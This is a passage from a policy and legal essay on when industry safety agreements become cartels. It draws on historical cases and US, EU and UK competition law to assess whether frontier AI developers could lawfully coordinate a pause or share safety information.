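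The reply was wrong, because a device with a delay is safe if it sits high enough above the danger level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME's committee conceded that the code did not prohibit delays. But it added a warning about them that James had suggested, and customers remained reluctant to buy.

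After the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Hydrolevel's difficulties in 1974, ASME investigated, cleared every official and praised James for being forthright. It never discovered that he had helped write the original letter. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but had to sell its assets for salvage value before the trial. The Supreme Court held ASME liable although it had gained nothing from the scheme, and the parties eventually settled for $4.75 million.

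The second case concerned the National Electrical Code, which the private National Fire Protection Association publishes and many governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit (the tubing that protects electrical wires). A manufacturer of plastic conduit asked for approval too, and one of the association's expert panels agreed in December 1979, but the members still had to confirm the decision at their annual meeting. Steel producers argued that burning plastic would give off toxic fumes. They also agreed to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

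Allied Tube, the largest US producer of steel conduit, paid the dues and expenses of 155 people so that they could join a standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it lost by four votes. A plastic conduit manufacturer appealed to the association's board and failed, then sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that the steel companies had in effect been petitioning lawmakers, but higher courts disagreed.

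Allied had followed the association's rules, and its concern about fumes may have been sincere. It could have presented its evidence to the meeting with little legal risk. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* says that antitrust law would not generally condemn a company for giving a standards body accurate information about the safety of a competitor's product. The harm came from how the steel companies secured the decision. A body that sets standards for AI models would risk the same harm if developers could fill its meetings with their supporters or rule on a competitor's safeguards.

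### Four agreements that probably served the public

The US utilities that ran nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The utilities agreed to report such incidents to one another and to let INPO inspect their plants. This also served their own interests, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant.

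The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) grades each plant after an inspection. Chief executives see one another's grades at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its supervision over those years, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's warnings brought little change until the NRC shut the plant in 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty.

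The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its inspection reports confidential, so the public has to trust a private industry group about the safety of its own members. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO's reports from critics of nuclear power who had asked for them. The secrecy did less damage to competition than it might in other industries, because most utilities then had a monopoly in their own territory and lost no customers by helping one another.

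The market for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, was more competitive. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation into the 1980s, then supported international limits in 1986. The following year governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required cutting CFCs by about half. In March 1988 DuPont refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. It reversed its decision within weeks, after a scientific panel reported new evidence of ozone loss.

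The Montreal Protocol restricted the output of ozone-depleting chemicals, and like a cartel, it could have enriched the existing producers. The US government gave them production allowances based on their 1986 output, and scarcity raised the price of what they could still sell. But Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, partly to take back that windfall. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, later, money to help them do so. The ozone layer is now recovering. Governments rather than producers set the limits, so the case is better evidence for regulation that happens to be profitable for producers than for private agreements.

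The Asilomar moratorium began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking fellow scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria might acquire resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumor viruses. The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced it with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these precautions in 1976.

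The signatories gave up experiments they wanted to do, and their own laboratories faced the same limits as those outside the group. The pause also had a clear endpoint. Yet its benefit is hard to establish, because the feared dangers did not appear and the authorities soon relaxed the guidelines. The pause may have let scientists find that out safely, or it may only have delayed useful work by several months. The scientists competed for discoveries and prestige, but they had almost nothing to sell. Genentech, the first major company to build on the technique, was founded in 1976.

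Companies that make DNA to order compete with each other, and a customer could misuse their products to build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen both their customers and the sequences they order. Two companies had earlier proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check. Critics objected that it would miss threats that a human expert would catch, and the consortium's protocol kept the human review.

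Members of the consortium pay for screening that outside competitors can skip, so the agreement puts them at a disadvantage unless customers or governments insist on screening. Prices for synthetic DNA continued to fall steeply after 2009, which would be surprising if the members were restricting supply. It is less clear how much the agreement has improved safety. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments.

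### Responsible Care, an open program without sanctions

An agreement can leave competition unharmed and still do little for safety. The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the program's codes on matters such as pollution, accidents and transport, but it did not make them prove they had followed the codes, and it expelled no one for ignoring them.

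*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution. It followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that plants had to report to the government. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

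The most natural explanation is that members benefited from the program's reputation whether or not they did the work. The comparison does not prove this, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed in ways the data do not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this problem and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study the same year, they found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Members may have focused on preventing accidents because the public notices an explosion sooner than a slow release of chemicals.

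Responsible Care and INPO each followed a disaster that had damaged a whole industry's reputation. INPO also had inspections, grades that other chief executives could see, insurance premiums that depended on those grades, and a regulator able to close a plant. These probably explain much of the difference in results. Such enforcement does not show that an agreement is honest, because a price cartel also needs to inspect and punish its members.

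### Which features separated the cases

| Feature | Five harmful cases | Four beneficial cases | Did it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real danger or environmental problem | All | All | No |
| Members had something to gain | All | At least the nuclear operators and DuPont | No |
| Government encouraged the cooperation | US carmakers, detergents | At least the nuclear operators and CFC producers | No |
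| Members hid important information from outsiders | At least the boiler code, detergents and German carmakers | Nuclear operators | Not reliably |
| Members agreed on prices or on how far to compete in reducing the danger | Detergents, German carmakers, allegedly US carmakers | None | Yes, for these three |
| Competitors controlled a decision on a rival's product | Boiler code, plastic conduit | None | Yes, for these two |
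| The disputed restriction plausibly served the stated aim | Doubtful for plastic conduit, no for the rest | All | Mostly, with hindsight |

The features that companies usually cite in their own defense did not separate the cases. Features of the particular restriction in dispute were more useful, but they were often invisible at the time. The detergent program's published aims did not mention prices, and ASME's own inquiry missed that James had helped draft the original letter about boilers.

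We cannot tell from nine cases how reliable any of these features is. Even if the four beneficial cases were a random sample of genuine agreements, a feature that half of all genuine agreements share would be missing from all four about 6 percent of the time, so its absence here is weak evidence that it is rare. The sample is also not random. We know about the harmful cases because someone sued or confessed, so the sample leaves out every cartel that stayed secret, and the beneficial cases were included because they have a good reputation.

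The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to honesty. The nuclear utilities rarely competed for customers, the scientists at Asilomar had little to sell, and governments wrote the limits on CFCs. Only the DNA companies made a private agreement with direct commercial competitors, and nobody has measured how much danger it prevented. The cases show that a cartel can form within a worthwhile program with official support, but they are much weaker evidence that frontier developers, who compete for the same customers, could agree to hold back without forming one.

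## What competition law allows rivals to agree on

US courts judge an agreement among rivals by its effect on competition, not by whether the danger it addresses is real, so developers could prove that a pause would prevent a catastrophe and still lose. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main statute, bans all agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains someone, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A court first asks whether the companies agreed at all, and then whether their agreement falls under the per se rule or the rule of reason. Under the rule of reason, it must also decide which benefits count in the agreement's favor.

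### Parallel conduct and agreement

Section 1 does not apply to a company that decides on its own to slow down, even if its rivals do the same. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers sued the regional companies that had inherited AT&T's local monopolies. They alleged that the companies had conspired to obstruct newcomers and stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that the companies had behaved alike. They also quoted the head of one company as saying that competing in another's territory might "turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right".

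The Court ruled that this was not enough. Companies in a concentrated market may watch one another, see that restraint suits them all, and hold back without breaking the law. A complaint must therefore contain facts that suggest an agreement, though it need not show that one is probable. The Court wanted this check at the start because the search for evidence in antitrust cases is so expensive that companies may settle even weak claims to avoid it. In *Starr v. Sony BMG* (2010), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found enough such facts and revived a case against record companies. The subscribers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google will have to meet the same standard.

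This part of the law distinguishes agreements from independent decisions, whether the resulting restraint is good or bad. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that fear a catastrophe may each hold back without communicating. That would be lawful, as would independent restraint that only raised prices. If the same two firms exchanged promises because neither could trust the other to hold back, they would risk a lawsuit, however much the promises reduced the danger.

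Rivals can also reach an agreement without meeting, by announcing their plans in public. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) describes how eight airlines allegedly did this from 1988 to 1990. At least once every workday, each airline sent its fare changes to a company the airlines jointly owned, which passed them on to the others. An airline that wanted higher fares would post them with a future starting date. If its rivals posted the same fares and date, they all raised prices that day; otherwise, the airline could postpone the date and keep negotiating. A Continental employee wrote that an increase could wait "until we have the full cooperation of all participating . . . carriers".

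Airlines could punish one another in the same way. In April 1989 American was selling discount tickets on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago when Delta offered the discount on all its flights on that route. American responded with the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with an end date a few days away. Delta cut back its discount, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. Some travelers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994), investigators estimated that the whole scheme had inflated fares by up to $1.9 billion. The airlines settled, so no court decided whether the account was true.

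Under the settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice, airlines could still talk publicly about fare changes they were considering, provided they gave no effective dates and no amounts for particular routes. By analogy, a frontier developer can safely explain why it thinks the industry should move more slowly. It would take a much greater risk by announcing that it would withhold a certain kind of model starting March 1, and then repeatedly moving the date until its rivals announced the same.

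A statement by Anthropic falls between these two. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Because the offer depends on what rivals do, a plaintiff could call it an invitation to collude. But it contained no date or technical limit that a rival could accept simply by copying it, and Anthropic made it in an essay also meant for policymakers and the public.

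### Which rule applies

Courts ordinarily apply the per se rule to agreements that fix prices, divide markets or limit output, because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. Felstead notes that courts may instead apply the rule of reason to an output limit when judges have little experience with that type of arrangement, or when the product could not exist without some restraint. Football teams, for example, could not sell a contest without agreeing on the size of the field and the number of players.

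The per se rule may also not apply to an ancillary restraint, which is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The idea goes back to the 1711 English case *Mitchel v. Reynolds*, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. The promise made the bakery easier to sell, and the court upheld it. If two rival bakers had simply agreed that one would close, their agreement would not have supported a sale.

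Suppose two developers build a model together to test safeguards. They could probably agree that neither will sell it, since each might otherwise refuse to contribute its best methods. But they could not use the project to justify delaying their own commercial models unless the project required that delay.

A coordinated pause is hard to defend as an ancillary restraint because it usually has no joint project to support. Developers would have a better argument if they pooled researchers to investigate a newly found danger and withheld only the models that showed it, and only until the investigation ended. No court has ruled on such an arrangement, and a judge might decide that the developers had added the research to disguise the pause.

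### Why a court may ignore the danger

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its 69,000 members to quote a price until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would push engineers into cheap, careless work that endangered the public. The trial court struck down the rule without deciding whether this was true, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to decide. Congress had already chosen competition, so anyone who thinks competition is harmful in a particular industry must persuade Congress to exempt that industry. The Court called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, since badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious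 harm.

The society's argument even counted against it, because the rule could protect the public only by keeping prices up, and defending it on that ground meant admitting that it restrained competition. Developers defending a pause would have the same problem, because a pause reduces danger only if it stops companies from building or selling models. In the earlier example of developers A and B, an agreement to take care lowered the expected loss to outsiders from 400 to 100. A court that follows *Professional Engineers* would ignore that reduction, because it is not an effect on competition.

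Eight years later, in *F.T.C. v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the quality of a service. A group of fewer than 100 dentists had agreed not to send x-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. The dentists said that insurers who relied on x-rays alone would refuse to pay for care that patients needed, though one of the group's founders had told colleagues some years before that "the name of the game is money". All the justices rejected the dentists' argument as another claim that the market would lead customers to make dangerous choices, and added that the dentists had no good evidence of harm to patients.

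The dentists' case also makes some agreements easier to attack. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule of reason but did not require the FTC to define the market or measure the dentists' power in it. The FTC had shown that insurers in two parts of Indiana had been unable to get the x-rays they wanted, and that was enough. Customers who could show that a pact had delayed new models might likewise not have to prove how much market power the developers had.

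Official sympathy is not a defense either. The dentists claimed that it was against Indiana's policy for insurers' staff to evaluate x-rays. The Court answered that private collusion in line with a state's policy is immune only if the state actively supervises it. By the same logic, the governments that welcomed the safety commitments at Seoul probably did not protect the signatories from antitrust law.

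Brundage, Avin and colleagues concluded in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that US courts have consistently rejected safety as a defense of anticompetitive behavior. They also pointed out that cooperation among rivals can help competition, for example by making new products possible. Developers therefore have a stronger case if they argue that an agreement improves what customers can buy, rather than that it protects the public from competition.

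In a footnote in *Professional Engineers*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld some safety-related limits on how a company markets a product, when those limits did not harm competition and mainly served to protect the public from injury or the seller from liability. The Court cited the example of *Tripoli Co. v. Wella Corp.* (1970), in which a manufacturer of professional hair products had stopped a wholesaler from selling them to the general public. But that manufacturer restricted only its own distributor, which left rival manufacturers free to compete.

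Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, would have left open whether professional rules could ever be justified by benefits other than greater competition. He still thought the society's rule was far too broad to be justified by better engineering, because it stopped clients from comparing prices even when they had given every engineer full information about the project.

The best remaining argument is that safety is part of a product's quality. If developers agree on a common test for whether a model leaks its users' private data, customers can compare models more easily, and developers have more reason to compete on privacy. The argument is weaker for a test of whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, since most of the people it protects are not customers. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient about AI because its worst risks fall on such people. That is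 a strong moral point, but under *Professional Engineers* it helps the defense only if a court treats AI as a special case.

Developers could also argue that a pause would leave customers with more products in the long run, because a catastrophe would destroy the market. A court can consider this argument because it treats the danger as an effect on output. But the judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and might well decide that the developers were again claiming that competition is unsafe.

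### Asking the government for a common limit

Rivals may jointly ask the government for a law that restricts competition, even if they hope to profit from it. Lawyers call this protection the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, the Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning for laws that would hurt competing trucking companies. The doctrine is so well established that the settlement with the airlines expressly allowed them to keep discussing legislation and government policy together.

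Frontier developers can therefore meet to draft a bill that would require them all to pause, and they can lobby for it together, but they cannot agree to pause while they wait for Congress to act. The protection is also limited when a private body writes the rules, and it did not cover the steel producers who packed the meeting on the electrical code. Nor does it cover sham lobbying, such as a series of baseless complaints meant only to delay a rival.

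American law is thus most tolerant of lobbying for regulation, the route that Yandle's bootleggers took. Developers that persuade Congress to pass a needlessly expensive licensing rule are not liable under the Sherman Act for doing so, while developers that privately agree on a cheaper and equally effective limit may face triple damages. One reason for the difference is that legislators can hear from the rule's opponents and can be voted out. But the legality of a lobbying campaign is not evidence that the rule it supports is good.

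### Sharing, testing and standards

Information about dangers is the easiest for rivals to share, because sharing it does not make anyone compete less. The risk comes from the business information that may accompany it. Felstead warns that sharing release dates, prices or access to unreleased models can make rivals more cautious about competing, even without a formal agreement. In the airline case, the government challenged both the shared fare system and the price agreements that airlines had allegedly reached through it. Developers can lower the risk by sending reports through an independent body that removes the model's name and planned release date.

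Joint testing and research usually fall under the rule of reason. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this for many joint ventures that companies set up by contract, and for standards organizations when they develop standards. It does not cover agreements that restrict the sale of the participants' products or divide a market among them. Felstead gives examples of such agreements that research partners could make. Two developers might agree that one will serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work, or they might agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more safety research. Courts would probably condemn either agreement under the per se rule, even if the developers spent all the extra money on safety.

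Courts also tend to judge safety standards under the rule of reason, because a good standard can help customers compare products. How a group writes and applies a standard matters more than its subject, as Hydrolevel's successful lawsuit against the boiler engineers' society showed. A standard is legally safer if it sets a minimum that each company can exceed, such as at least 20 tests before each release. An agreement not to run or advertise more than 20 would repeat what the German carmakers did with exhaust cleaning.

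### The coordinated pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, contains the most detailed plan for a pause, and Felstead analyzes it at length. The plan starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and adjusting it, stops work on similar models, and does not publish related research. Other developers are warned and pause their work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and put precautions in place, and work resumes only when the models meet safety thresholds.

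Alaga and Schuett described four ways to put this into practice. Felstead found that the legal risk depends on how the developers commit themselves:

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, if it has no open or tacit agreement with rivals |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | High, with a considerable risk of per se condemnation |
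| Mutual auditor | Its contract with an auditor that all the developers use | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct contract |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None for obeying it |

A pause that each developer adopts on its own carries the least legal risk, but it is probably also the least effective kind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Anthropic has argued that if one company stopped alone, the main result would be that another company took the lead. A developer that fears this will want its rivals to be bound too, which would make the pause an agreement.

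Felstead regards this conflict as the central problem. A pause is more likely to work if the developers commit to it, notify one another of failed tests, verify that everyone has stopped and penalize anyone who cheats. Each of these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause would provide evidence of this kind of agreement, because they require the parties to settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

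The auditor is meant to reduce this problem by acting as an intermediary between the developers. Each signs its own contract, under which it pauses if one of its own models or a rival's fails the auditor's tests. Felstead thinks that independent, objective tests could support an argument for the rule of reason, by analogy with the football teams that need common rules. But one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. A court could also still infer an agreement from separate contracts. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred one among film distributors that had each accepted a cinema operator's terms, knowing that the operator had made the same demand of the others.

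A narrower design might keep much of the benefit. Each developer could promise the auditor only that it will pause its own models if they fail. If the auditor tested every frontier model, a rival's similar model would probably fail too, and the rival would have to pause it. This design would miss models too early in training to test, and developers might still struggle to explain why they all signed the same terms. But no company's output would depend on a competitor's test, so the arrangement would look less like a joint limit on supply.

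In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting another project that shares its values and cares about safety, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks the promise to stop competing is probably lawful by itself, because OpenAI could keep it without anyone's consent. But the other company would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two would then have an agreement that takes a competitor out of the market. The charter leaves the details to later negotiations, so it is hard to say more until OpenAI tries to act on the promise.

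Even if the courts applied the rule of reason to a pause, the developers would still have to overcome *Professional Engineers*, and they might spend years in court before learning whether they had. Any customer could sue for three times its losses, and state attorneys general could bring cases even if the federal agencies approved of the pause. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but he concludes that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against signing. No US court has ruled on a pause in AI development, so his analysis is a prediction, but the precedents he relies on are clear enough that a cautious lawyer would probably agree with it.

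### The European Union and Britain

A safety agreement has a better chance under European law than under American law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in the market. In principle any agreement can qualify, including one that limits output, whereas American courts applying the per se rule reject such a defense without considering it.

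In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to allow an agreement among the companies that made most of Europe's washing machines to stop producing and importing the least efficient ones. The Commission accepted that this reduced choice and could raise prices, but found that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. An agreement not to release AI models that fail a particular safety test would resemble this one, because developers could still compete with every model that passed. A general slowdown would be harder to defend, because it would hold back safe models along with dangerous ones.

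The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it evaluates standards. An agreement on a technical standard will normally be lawful if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply with it, and outsiders can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. For sustainability standards, which set requirements on matters such as pollution or animal welfare, the guidelines offer a safe harbor with more conditions:

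- All interested competitors can take part in a transparent process.
- Companies that do not want to join have no obligation to comply.
- Members remain free to set themselves a higher standard.
- Members exchange only the sensitive business information that the standard requires.
- Outsiders have effective access to the standard on equal terms.
- Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the members together have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

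A common set of minimum safety tests could meet most of these conditions. The leading developers together surely have more than 20 percent of the market for frontier models, so they would have to show that the tests did not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. A pause would not meet that condition if it significantly delayed better models. It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability, because the guidelines define the term broadly, including human rights and resilient infrastructure, but do not mention catastrophic risks from technology.

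Outside the safe harbor, the guidelines let companies count benefits to society as a whole, but only if the customers who bear the cost belong to the group that benefits and receive enough of the benefit to offset that cost. Many environmental agreements may not meet this condition because the customers may live far from the pollution. The condition may be easier to meet for an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe that would threaten everyone. Suppose that a pause costs each customer €60 in delayed improvements, and that regulators value preventing one death at €5 million. The pause would compensate customers if it reduced each one's risk of death by at least 12 in a million.

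That is a small reduction compared with the dangers some developers describe, but they would need objective and verifiable evidence for it. Whether the danger is real therefore matters in Europe in a way it does not in an American court. This helps developers who can document a specific danger, such as a model that gives working instructions for a weapon, but is little help to those with only a general forecast.

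The EU's highest court has also allowed some professional rules without requiring an exemption. In *Wouters* (2002), it let the Dutch bar ban partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law. But in *European Superleague* (2023), it ruled that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, so developers who agreed on a pause would probably have to rely on the exemption in Article 101(3).

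In a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, Hua and Belfield applied EU competition law to various ways developers might cooperate on responsible AI. They found tensions with the law that careful design could reduce. Joint research is among the easier cases. According to a 2023 EU regulation quoted by Felstead, joint research is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. An example would be a project between a developer with strong methods for testing models and another with spare computing power.

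British law has a similar exemption, which the country's Competition and Markets Authority interprets generously for agreements to fight climate change. Under its 2023 guidance on green agreements, companies making such agreements may count the benefits to all UK consumers, including those who never buy the product. If companies discuss their plan with the authority beforehand and the authority raises no concerns, it does not expect to take action against them later. The same approach would suit agreements to prevent AI catastrophes, whose benefits also extend far beyond the customers. Frontier developers could use the same reasoning, but the guidance covers only environmental agreements, so it would not protect them from enforcement.

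## Proposals for an antitrust safe harbor

Frontier developers have asked for legal protection since at least 2023. That year, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, Anthropic told a federal agency that regulators should explain which safety coordination antitrust law allows. Whether developers need protection depends partly on how much useful cooperation the law prevents. Most of the evidence on this comes from companies that would benefit from protection or from people campaigning for it.

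### Evidence that the law deters cooperation

The most specific testimony concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's stronger model. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI cooperate on safety. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation by foreign developers, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Employees of leading developers often say off the record that company lawyers' worries are a main reason for the lack of cooperation. The article is not a neutral source, because it defends a bill whose sponsors its writers' institute advised.

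Distillation is also a convenient example for the developers, because a copied model takes customers from the original. The copies may well be more dangerous, since anyone can download many of them and remove their safeguards. But developers would want to stop the copying even if it were harmless, so their complaint is weak evidence of how much they would cooperate at their own expense.

Leading AI developers kept cooperating after the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024, which is rough evidence that legal uncertainty is not the main obstacle. The Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead found few public details of how it works. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models later that year. By April 2026 both were sharing information with Google to detect distillation, according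 to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE). Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) also says that large companies have often kept collaborating despite the uncertainty. The firm stresses that small companies suffer more, but it has its own reason to do so because it is a venture capital firm that invests in startups.

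Cooperation might have grown faster with the guidelines in place. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did not test each other's unreleased models. That is plausible, but each company also had a commercial reason to keep its next product away from a rival. A safety project that a company dropped on its lawyers' written advice would be better evidence, but Just Security describes no such case outside distillation.

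Antitrust law has probably limited cooperation on information and testing without preventing it. The argument for protecting a coordinated pause depends much less on testimony, because the court precedents are enough to justify caution.

### From review letters to emergency agreements

The possible protections range from a letter about one project to a statute covering a class of agreements. The last two in this table are proposals.

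| Instrument | Who approves | What it covers | Liability that remains | What companies must disclose | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency that issues it | One plan, described in advance | Private and state lawsuits; the agency can also change its mind | The plan; the request and answer normally become public | No fixed date |
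| Agency guidelines | Nobody; companies judge for themselves | Cooperation that the agencies do not expect to challenge | Private and state lawsuits | Nothing | When the agencies withdraw them |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody; companies notify both agencies | Joint research, some joint production, standards development | Actual instead of triple damages, under the rule of reason | Members' names and the project's aims, in a public notice | No fixed date |
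| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Nobody | Sharing information about cyber threats and defenses | None for covered sharing | Nothing | On a set date, which Congress has extended for short periods |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | A federal official and the attorney general | Voluntary agreements that support national defense | None if members keep to the agreement and the rules | Their discussions, to officials who attend | After five years, unless renewed |
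| Supervised self-regulator | A new federal agency | Safety rules for every large developer | None for following approved rules | Proposed rules, for public comment | No date proposed |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Nobody; companies notify the Justice Department before a delay | Sharing information about six AI risks; agreed delays and limits | None if the companies prove good faith and a safety purpose | The risk and the planned restriction, kept from the public | No date |

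A business review letter requires no new law. Companies describe a plan before they carry it out, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. An FTC advisory opinion works similarly. Just Security objects that both often take months, which is too slow when researchers find a flaw that affects several companies' models. The agencies can work faster when they choose to. In March 2020 they promised answers within seven days on projects to fight Covid-19. A request for a review letter would also give enforcers details of the proposed collaboration. In September 2026 a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

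The 2000 guidelines that the agencies withdrew contained two safe harbors. One covered companies with no more than 20 percent of any affected market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent efforts of comparable ability remained outside it. If seven developers could do a certain kind of safety research, the research rule would have covered a collaboration between two of them, which leaves five outside, but not one among six, which leaves only one. The rule therefore suited small partnerships but not coordination to stop a race, which needs nearly everyone who might race. ICLE notes that the 20 percent rule did not apply to agreements that are illegal per se, so even a small group could not have relied on it for a pause.

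The agencies said they withdrew the guidelines partly because safe harbors might have no basis in the antitrust statutes and because the guidelines did not address AI, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. Under his chairmanship, the FTC and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026. They accepted comments until May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026).

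The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce the damages companies owe if they lose an antitrust suit over a joint project. Suppose a court finds that a joint research project cost 10 million subscribers $30 each, a total of $300 million. The companies would normally owe triple that amount, $900 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of them. If the companies had notified the agencies within 90 days of signing, they would owe $300 million.

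Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the act to output limits demonstrably linked to a danger, such as a newly discovered capability, under a transparent and time-limited process. This would exempt such limits from the per se rule and triple damages. But the developers could still lose under the rule of reason, because *Professional Engineers* would prevent the court from counting the danger in their favor unless Congress told courts to do so.

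The 2015 cybersecurity law removes antitrust liability for the sharing it covers. The agencies had already said that such sharing was unlikely to be a problem, but companies remained unsure, so Congress passed the law 20 months later. Just Security argues that the law made companies far more certain, though it may not have changed much about what was legal. Its expiry date has since undermined that certainty. The law lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it in November. A later extension ran only to September 30, 2026, so a company relying on the law after that date would need to check whether Congress has renewed it again. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law already covers part of AI safety research, but he recommends an explicit provision.

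Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has the strictest conditions of any existing instrument. A federal official must certify that the agreement is necessary for national defense. After consulting the head of the FTC, the attorney general must also find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. In return, members have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, but they lose it if a plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

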